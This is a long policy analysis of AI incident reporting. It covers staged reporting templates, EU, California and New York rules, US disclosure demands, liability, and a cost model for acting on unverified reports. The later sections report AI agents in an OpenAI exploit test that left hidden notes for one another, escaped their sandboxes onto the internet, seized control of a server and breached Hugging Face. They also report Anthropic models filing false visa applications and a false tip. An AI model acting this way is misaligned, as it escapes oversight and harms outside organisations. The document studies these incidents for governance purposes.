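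If a developer refuses to let anyone check a report, an authority that keeps waiting for verification rewards the refusal. A requirement to verify before acting therefore needs a right of access and a deadline. After the deadline, the authority could treat the report as valid until the developer allows a check. This would sometimes penalise an innocent company with trade secrets to protect, but the company could end the penalty by granting access to a tester bound to secrecy.

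## Reporting in stages: authorities first, the public later

A developer can also report a finding before it finishes checking, and correct the report later. Under staged reporting, it sends the authorities a short notice, marked as incomplete, within days. It then sends updates while it investigates and a final report once it knows what happened. The public may see a version at the end. An authority that is notified early can ask for logs before anyone deletes them. If the notice turns out to be wrong, only a few officials need to hear the correction.

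Some laws already allow reporting in stages. The EU accepts incomplete first reports, and California lets developers amend theirs. Deciding which events require a report is harder, and so is getting a company to write frankly about a failure when a plaintiff could later use the report against it.

### What goes into the first report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for staged reports. The company states whether its report is an initial, follow-up or final one. The authority gives the first report an ID number, which the company quotes in every later one so that nobody mistakes an update for a second incident. The first report only has to include what the company can reasonably know at that point: which system was involved, how people were using it, what kind of harm occurred and roughly how much, and what might have caused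 it. The company can provide a full analysis of the causes later.

The company ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown" for dates and for the size of the harm. This is more useful to an official than the word "preliminary" at the top of the page, because a company may know exactly when it noticed a problem but have no idea how many people it affected. The template also separates what the system did from why it did it. The reporter is instructed to describe observable behaviour in one box and leave causal explanations for a different part of the form. This is sensible for AI because a faulty test and a misbehaving model can produce the same transcript.

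The template has no such scale for the suspected cause, although that is probably the entry most likely to change. A company can tick "unknown" in a list of possible factors, but it can't say how sure it is of the factors it does tick. The template also fits near misses badly. Reporters must choose a type of harm, and a company whose agent nearly caused harm would have to choose "other".

The sample below shortens the template and adds a note on how sure the company is of the cause and a list of what it still has to check. In it, Norwell, an invented company, was running an internal test of a coding agent when customers' files began to disappear.

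| Entry | Initial report, 4 March | Follow-up report, 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | Blank (the authority assigns 0114) | 0114 |
| Start date | 1 March (estimated) | 22 February (known) |
| Detection date | 3 March (known) | 3 March (known) |
| Return to normal | Unknown; Norwell has switched the agent off | 10 March (known) |
| What happened | The agent deleted files from customers' storage | No change |
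| Customers affected | About 40 (estimated) | 3 (known); the other 37 had deleted their own files |
| Economic damage | Unknown | $12,000 (estimated) |
| Suspected cause | The agent got past an access control (unconfirmed) | An engineer had left a working password in the test files, and the agent used it (confirmed from logs) |
| Still to check | February access logs; customers' backups | Whether other models would use the password |

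The estimated number of affected customers fell from 40 to three, but the deletions had started a week earlier than Norwell thought. Someone who read only the first report would have thought the damage was wider and briefer than it was. An official who saw "estimated" beside the 40 had good reason to ask for the February logs before alarming 40 customers. A newspaper that received the same report would probably have run a headline about an agent that broke through a company's security.

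The format doesn't guarantee that officials will use it well. Sidhu and colleagues offer the template as a starting point and report no trial of it with companies or regulators. In the laboratory experiments on corrected claims, people often kept relying on the first version. An official who has spent two weeks working from a figure of 40 customers may also keep relying on it after it is corrected.

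People who design these forms also disagree about how much to ask for on the first day. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template calls for a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. Frameworks from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, use detailed categories of causes from the outset. Detailed categories make reports easier to compare, but early on they encourage guessing. The Commission's open questions may produce vague answers unless a formal investigation follows, and the EU's rules don't require an independent one.

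### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, usually in both directions and before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, which the developer's technical, legal and security teams normally lead. In the invented case, Norwell responds by switching off the agent and restoring the files, reports by sending the form, and shares by warning other developers that agents may use any password they come across.

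Most reporting laws don't cover an alarming evaluation score because it isn't an event. The Forum suggests that developers share such results voluntarily. For example, a developer might brief an agency on preliminary findings from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The Forum runs a scheme of this kind among its members, who agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum piloted the scheme with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says that the first year led to concrete safety improvements. It gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were. Governments weren't yet part of the scheme in May 2026, so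 a regulator facing a release decision couldn't count on hearing about a preliminary result this way.

The Forum also warns that deadlines set as if a company already knew the root cause either place an unrealistic burden on the company or produce "premature and unreliable reports". This objection applies strongly to requiring a complete report within days, but much less to a first report like Norwell's, which can leave the cause open.

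Its other warnings are harder to answer. Companies will tell their rivals less about problems if doing so also creates a duty to report them to a regulator. An authority that can receive reports may still lack the staff to act on them. Staged reporting adds to the staff's workload because each incident generates several documents, and someone has to check what has changed between them.

### What the rules require

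Three sets of rules already use some form of staged reporting. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use for hiring. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act's requirements for the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models.

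| | Article 73, EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a breach of model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it |
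| First report due | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, an appropriate authority such as the police |
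| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same duty applies | Public-records requests can't reach the reports, but officials may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government |
| Incomplete reports | Allowed if a complete report follows | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer may file an amended report |

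New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act would have covered only events that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least a billion dollars in damage.

Article 73's deadlines will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the National Law Review, a legal news site, reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for those systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the Code is more relevant than Article 73 to developers of frontier models.

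The Code comes closest of these rules to full staging. If a company learns of a serious cybersecurity breach and takes ten weeks to resolve it, the AI Office should receive the first report by day 5, updates by about days 33 and 61, and the final report by day 130. If the office accepted only the final report, it could wait four months longer for its first information.

California's looser scheme lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to, so a mistaken first report could stay uncorrected in the state's files. The 15-day limit also leaves time for a fair amount of checking before the first report, which makes that report less likely to be wrong but less useful for a release decision due that week.

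Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would bring staged reporting to the whole United States, but it is only a proposal.

### Two answers to the same breach

As GovAI reports, California officials did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities of it.

California's answer is easy to understand because three of the four categories in its definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have reported any from the breach. That left only the fourth category, deception of the developer.

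The EU Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that applies even if no one is injured, which may be why OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. OpenAI could also have notified them as a precaution, so the notification doesn't prove that the breach met an EU threshold.

Under both systems, whether an incident gets reported depends heavily on luck. If Hugging Face's defences had held, the agents would have behaved in much the same way and revealed just as much about how OpenAI's controls failed, but there would have been less harm to report, and perhaps nobody would have been notified. The template doesn't solve this problem, because a company fills it in only after deciding that an event counts.

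### The American demand for immediate disclosure

In September 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer on CNA, a Singapore news channel. Older laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, so a company that takes a month to decide can still meet the deadline. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. But these laws may not cover a model that tries to deceive its testers.

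The White House tried to change this with a statement on 9 October. Anthropic had just told the government that its models had misused official systems, including the State Department's visa form. The Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called notification and repair "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delay.

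It is unclear whether anyone can enforce this. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement set out no penalties or enforcement mechanism. The task force based its authority on Trump's reasons for creating it and on a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Trump has described the developers' commitments as "morally binding", which is weaker than a legal duty. A company that stays silent could still face action under other laws. CNA notes, for instance, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company for concealing known security weaknesses. But the offence would be deceiving consumers, so ignoring the White House would not by itself break that law.

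The demand also leaves "incident" and "immediately" undefined. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. That timing would probably have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit, if either law had covered the events.

The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". A company can rarely be both immediate and fully transparent, because it doesn't yet have the full account on the day it discovers a problem. Telling the public at once also removes the main advantage of reporting in stages, which is that a mistake reaches only a few people. The case for telling the affected organisations immediately is much stronger, since they may need to secure their own systems. Anthropic published a report the next day, 9 October, that confirmed several incidents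 but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

### A process still under design

The task force held its first formal meeting less than a week later and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, 16 October, the standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

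The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* divides the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of the preparation happens before a test begins. A developer should give its agents only the access they need, assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and have a quick way to shut them down. It should also hold drills, score incidents by severity and give outsiders a way to report problems.

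That channel for outsiders could catch many incidents that a company's own monitoring would miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. These were ordinary service failures, so the share might be different for agents that escape a test.

The practices define a near miss as an event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Their examples go beyond hacking and include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and control of physical equipment. Norwell's agent would probably count even after the correction, because nobody had told it to use the password or delete the files. But the practices are voluntary.

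*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) reports that by 12 November, Michael could describe progress on national reporting standards. MeriTalk reports that the task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which puts the deadline in February 2027.

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to some earlier dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones from a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they will adopt minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of the listed milestones is a deadline for reporting an incident. Auditors may help verify later reports, but in early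 December American developers still faced a demand for immediate disclosure, with no settled form, definition or time limit.

### When a report can end up in court

The main obstacle to reporting in stages is legal. In its first report, Norwell put the number of affected customers at 40 and said it suspected that its agent had got past an access control. A customer's lawyer could read both statements to a jury. Norwell could cite its follow-up report in response, but it would have to explain why it had written something untrue. Its lawyers would have preferred to write "unknown" in every box of the first report, and the template allows nearly that. An authority could discourage such answers by also asking what the company has done so far to find the missing information.

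American companies have particular reason to worry, because the government that wants their reports is also preparing to bring cases. The FTC's chair sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes. That group is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated aims don't include using incident reports as evidence, but a cautious lawyer would want a written promise that it won't use them that way.

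The Super Intelligence Force discussed the problem at its November meeting, and accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Its source was an anonymous official. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's account also concerns the victims of attacks, in sectors such as banking and energy.

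In the Hugging Face breach, relief for victims would have covered Hugging Face, and relief for developers would have covered OpenAI. Relief for victims looks better supported, because Geller quotes the task force directly and CNA cites an administration statement. It would encourage victims to come forward but do little for a developer deciding how much to admit about its own model.

Even the broader version would have large gaps. A federal agency's promise not to act doesn't stop a customer from suing or a state from prosecuting, and 12 months is short compared with many lawsuits. A law would give firmer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. This protection helps companies exchange information about digital threats. In November, CNA reported that the act was due to expire in December.

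If reporting an incident gave a company full immunity, the company would have less reason to prevent the next one, and the people it harmed might get nothing. A narrower rule would keep the early report itself out of court but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Norwell's customers could still recover the cost of their files, but they couldn't use its first guess of 40 to inflate the claim. The rule shouldn't protect reports that the company knew were false. The narrower rule seems better than full immunity, though it wouldn't reassure a company that mainly fears drawing attention to an incident nobody else has noticed.

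### Confidential reports and outside checks

Confidentiality keeps trade secrets and unfixed flaws from the public, but it doesn't solve the court problem, because a judge may still be able to see the report. It also prevents independent researchers, whose work has been important so far, from checking the company's account. CNA reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If the authority receiving a confidential report lacks the expertise to test it, the developer may be the only one who ever checks the finding.

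A default publication date would help. The authority could publish the final report on that date, with sensitive parts removed, unless the company gave a specific reason for delay, such as an unfixed flaw. California plans to publish yearly summaries with anonymised totals from 2027, but these are a poor substitute for the reports because nobody can reproduce a finding from totals.

Outsiders would need more detail than most final reports are likely to contain. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, outputs, model version and settings in logs that reveal any tampering. They acknowledge that this conflicts with privacy, since the logs may contain users' data and attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Publishing the full logs is therefore often unreasonable, even when the company has nothing to hide. For many incidents, though, the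 company could release the model version, the settings and a reconstruction of the task without any user data. If outsiders can still use that model, this might be enough for them to see whether it misbehaves again.

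## How to decide whether to act now or wait for verification

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient at once and waiting for a test result. They may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy, which is toxic. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these examples to show that the right level of certainty depends on how much harm would come from treating someone who doesn't have the disease and from not treating someone who does.

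An official with an unverified report about an AI model has a similar choice between restricting the model now and leaving it on the market while someone checks the report. A short calculation with illustrative numbers can show which facts matter most to that choice.

### How likely the report is to be right

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, of which 50 have some dangerous ability. The 5% is the prior, the probability of danger before anyone runs a test. A test detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, so it flags 40 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same answer directly:

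0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.296

The test is fairly good, but most of its alarms are false because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one.

A second team runs an independent, equally accurate test on the 135 flagged models. It flags 32 of the 40 dangerous ones and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. A model flagged by both tests therefore has about a 77% chance of being dangerous. If the second result is negative, the chance falls to about 9%.

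These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test always repeats the first one's result, the probability stays at 30%. If a shared bug causes half of the first test's false alarms and makes the second test repeat them, two positives raise the probability to only about 38%. Before counting a second result, the official should ask how the second test differed from the first.

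### The cost of waiting and the cost of restricting

Let p be the probability that the report is right, h the daily harm if it is right and nobody acts, and T the number of days verification takes. If the official waits, the expected harm is p × h × T. A restriction costs c for each day it lasts, plus a fixed cost F for the interruption, such as customers having to rebuild their products around another model. Assuming that the restriction prevents all the harm, it is the better choice when

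phT > cT + F

In this example, p = 0.296, h = $5 million, c = $1 million and F = $10 million. If verification takes 5 days, waiting costs $7.4 million in expected harm and restricting costs $15 million, so the official should wait. If it takes 30 days, waiting costs $44.4 million and restricting costs $40 million, so the official should restrict. The two options cost the same at about 21 days, when the savings from the lower daily cost of restricting equal its fixed cost.

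A second test can reverse either answer:

| Evidence so far | Probability that the report is right | Expected harm from waiting 5 days (restricting costs $15 million) | Expected harm from waiting 30 days (restricting costs $40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 30% | $7.4 million | $44.4 million |
| Two independent positives | 77% | $19.3 million | $115.7 million |
| One positive, one negative | 9% | $2.1 million | $12.8 million |

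With these costs, the official needs a probability above 60% to justify a 5-day restriction, but only about 27% to justify a 30-day one. Below 20%, the expected harm per day is less than the daily cost of restricting, so a restriction of any length is unjustified.

The inequality slightly overstates the cost of restricting early because it includes all of F. If the report is right, the official may have to restrict the model later and incur F anyway. Counting F only when the report is wrong reduces it to about $7 million and moves the break-even point to about 15 days. If the developer could fix the flaw without interrupting the service, the original figure of 21 days would be more accurate.

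An official can also usually choose a narrower measure than a total suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For example, the reported danger might arise mainly when the model runs code, and switching off that feature might prevent 80% of the harm for $1 million at the start plus $0.2 million a day. Over 5 days, the measure would cost $2 million and leave $1.5 million of expected harm, for a total of $3.5 million, which is less than half the cost of waiting. Over 30 days, the total would be about $16 million, far below the cost of either waiting or a full suspension. The narrower measure is worthwhile if verification takes more than about one day.

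A restriction has to target the feature that causes most of the harm. If switching off code prevented only 20% of the harm, the official would spend $2 million over 5 days to save $1.5 million. A first report that describes what the model did is therefore more useful than one that gives only a risk score.

### When sharing the report makes things worse

Suppose a developer has one positive result and needs 5 days to check it. If the developer tells nobody and leaves the model running, the expected harm is $7.4 million. If the developer tells an official who restricts the model after every report, the cost is $15 million, roughly double. An official who applies the inequality would find that waiting is cheaper and leave the model running, so sharing would add nothing to the expected harm.

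Sharing may also speed up verification. If the official's own laboratory can cut it from 5 days to 3, the expected harm falls to $4.4 million. In that case, an automatic restriction would cost $13 million, so sharing is worthwhile on average if the chance of an automatic restriction is below about 35%. A developer that fears one could send the report to a different authority or agree on the response beforehand, as Bommasani and colleagues' "blueprint" would allow.

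If verification takes 30 days, sharing the report costs slightly less than silence even when the official always restricts, at $40 million compared with $44.4 million. Overreaction is therefore a stronger argument against sharing when verification is quick, although keeping the report private for only a few days also costs less.

Early information can leave even a sensible recipient worse off. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a worked example in which a decision-maker receives advice from an AI system and then chooses how much further information to buy. With the advice, the decision-maker spends less on information but loses more from worse decisions than it saves, and ends up about 21% worse off than without the advice. The example concerns AI advice rather than incident reports, and its numbers are invented, but it suggests that an authority should keep paying for its own checks after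 it starts receiving reports from companies.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The inequality treats the official's choice as final until verification ends, but the official can often learn something in the meantime and change course. Option value is the value of being able to do so.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a simplified example. A landowner can preserve a forest or irreversibly clear it for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

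At even odds, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Preserving it for now and deciding later is worth 230, because the owner can still clear the forest if it turns out to be worth little.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting, because both choices may be partly irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where a government can't recover money spent on cutting emissions or go back and prevent warming that happened while it waited. Similarly, restricting an AI model can drive customers away for good, while leaving it unrestricted can do permanent damage. Delay is also worthless if nobody learns anything from it, so an official who waits without arranging a test accepts the extra harm for no benefit.

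Running a quick test before deciding can lower the expected cost. Suppose full verification takes 30 days, but another team can run the second test described above in 2 days. The official leaves the model on the market for those 2 days, then restricts it for the remaining 28 only if the result is positive. The expected cost is about $23 million: $3 million of harm during the test, $11.7 million for restrictions after positive results, and $8.3 million of harm from dangers the test misses. Restricting at once would cost $40 million and waiting the full 30 days would cost $44.4 million, so testing first saves about $17 million compared with the cheaper of those two options.

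Doctors have a formal version of this rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities from a test's accuracy and the harms of treatment. The doctor does nothing if the chance of disease is below the lower one, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and otherwise tests and acts on the result. With the figures above, the official should ignore reports with less than about a 4% chance of being right, restrict at once above about 56%, and order the 2-day test in between. A further test helps only if its result could change the decision (*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*).

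Restricting a technology can also slow learning about its effects. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where wider use reveals the effects, from learning by waiting, where people find out more just because time passes. Wider use may do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far a company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. In their model, this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much the company cares about harm to others.

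An official with an unverified report might do the equivalent by barring new customers from a model for a week. Existing use would continue to produce evidence, and a later suspension would affect fewer people. But the official would still need to estimate how likely the danger is, because Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee assumes a known prior.

### Deciding in advance when to stop testing

An official who keeps asking for one more test may never act, but stopping as soon as the results look alarming produces too many false alarms. For example, if a tester applies an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

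Sequential testing avoids both problems by fixing the stopping rule before the test begins. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a plan for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of mistake to accept.

Suppose an official would restrict a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs but would accept one that misbehaves in 1%. Each bad run is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so it multiplies the evidence for danger by 10. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. To keep each kind of error to roughly 5%, the tester stops when the running product, starting from 1, reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. The official would restrict the model if a second bad run occurred by the 19th run, and clear it if the first 31 runs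 were all clean. Otherwise, testing would continue.

A test with a fixed number of runs would need 61 runs to keep both error rates below 5%. In Wald's sequential test, a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 73% chance of passing after 31 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among tests for choosing between two such hypotheses with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average. An unlucky sequence can still take more than 61 runs.

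The rule is especially useful for AI because testers often stop early. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, notes that testers stop when they run out of money, see interim results, or learn that a provider is retiring the model. Ordinary statistical tests are invalid when the results influence the stopping point. The paper uses a running score that remains valid even if the tester stops because "the budget ran out".

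Such flexibility can require many more runs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a test that stops once it has shown that a model's failure rate is above or below a chosen limit. With its formula, it would take about 1,200 runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, even if the model never failed. The formula is simple but inefficient when failures are rare, so an official with only a few days to decide would probably want one that needs fewer runs.

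The choice of what to compare results with can matter more than the statistical method. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a version of Wald's method to old death records, including those of older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. The method could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison. It raised no alarm about a team of heart surgeons in London. The study was retrospective, so the researchers already knew about the murders when they chose the comparison.

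For AI tests, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold for a dangerous capability while designing the evaluation. This makes it harder for a developer to move the threshold after a bad result, but it doesn't guarantee an answer by the release date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, points out that a rule that fixes one outcome leaves another uncertain. Wald's method, for example, fixes the error rates and lets the duration vary. An official with a deadline has to accept higher error rates or decide beforehand what happens if the test is still running.

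### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the right numbers to use, and this is the biggest gap. Measured error rates could replace the 80% and 10%, but the prior is harder to estimate. With a 1% prior, one positive result gives a probability of about 7%, too low to justify the full restriction however long verification takes. With a 20% prior, it gives 67%, enough to justify the restriction even if verification takes 5 days. Two officials who agree about everything else could reach opposite decisions because they started with different priors.

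An official doesn't always need an exact probability. Expected harm rises in proportion to p, so an official who thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should make the same immediate choice as one who is sure it is 30%. The difference between them matters if further evidence could show whether 10% or 50% is right. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a planner in this position, who learns about future costs while deciding when to adopt an irreversible policy.

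Estimates of harm are no more reliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its misuse limits on expected harm, but finds that expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, a key input for biological risk, are still missing.

The calculation also assumes that harm accumulates steadily, at h per day. But a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other systems, as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns. Suppose that, if the report is right, there is also a 0.1% chance each day of a $10 billion disaster. This adds $10 million to h, so acting now becomes the better choice if verification would take more than about 3 days, instead of 21. If the chance is 0.01%, the threshold is about 13 days. The decision then depends mainly on a tiny probability, of a kind that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody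 can estimate reliably.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether cost-benefit analysis has any role when uncertainty is great and the losses could be devastating. It considers the alternative of the precautionary principle, which allows regulation before the science is settled. Critics say the principle can forbid every option, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. For an official with an unverified report, a reasonable compromise may be to run the cost-benefit calculation with several estimates of the disaster's harm and see whether an inexpensive, narrow measure does well under most of them.

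Finally, the calculation does not account for the stake that people who send reports often have in the decision. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) studies this problem in drug approval, where a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides whether to pay for a trial. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the regulator sees data only from companies that choose to take part, which changes how often its tests lead to mistakes.

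The effect on AI reports could be large. Suppose a rival company runs the original test ten times, with independent errors, and reports only a positive result. A safe model will produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. A dangerous model will almost certainly produce a positive too, so the report raises the probability of danger from 5% to only about 7%, instead of 30%. The official could correct for this by asking how many tests the company ran, but would need a way to check the answer, such as a register that companies must fill in before testing.

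The rule also gives a developer a reason to cooperate, because refusing access to its model prolongs verification, and a longer verification makes a suspension more likely. A rival that wants the suspension has a reason to prolong verification, so the official shouldn't let the rival control how long it takes.

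## What late reporting cost in the incidents of 2026

In most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, weeks or months passed before the authorities or the public heard anything, so officials couldn't consider the incidents in any decisions they made during that time. A reporting deadline can shorten only the part of the delay that comes after a company learns of the incident.

| Case | Occurred | Detected | Authority or affected party told | Published |
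|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, 13 July at the latest; by OpenAI, 20 July | Police by 16 July; Hugging Face learned the source on 20 July | 16 July, 21 July, 26 August |
| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear |
| Google incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
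| Anthropic's model attacks a GitHub project | July | Unclear | Unclear | 23 October |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model files false visa applications | Unclear | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Agents probe a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | Unclear | 28 September | 28 September |
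| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | October | Unclear | Unclear | November |

Long delays before disclosure are normal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure. That figure includes both the time taken to detect an incident and the time taken to notify others, and it leaves out incidents that never became public.

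### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into software. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they could install software from a shared server.

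According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the first signs of trouble appeared in May. During training runs that month, agents began leaving notes for one another on the shared server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found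 another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had identified a message board only eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

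This is the clearest harm from delay in the nine cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from test runs OpenAI launched after the restart. If the May and June observations had persuaded the July responders to keep the tests paused, those runs wouldn't have happened. But the information was held up inside one company, so a duty to report to outsiders would have helped only indirectly.

If OpenAI had been obliged to report near misses within 72 hours, an authority would have received a first report on the 5 July incident by 8 July, three days before the attack. The report would probably have described a compromised server that the company had already repaired. An official might have learned of the May observations by asking whether the agents had been communicating or had reached the internet before, but three days is very little time for that. The duty might have done more good by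 making OpenAI gather its own staff's observations before writing the report.

### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it didn't know whose AI system was responsible.

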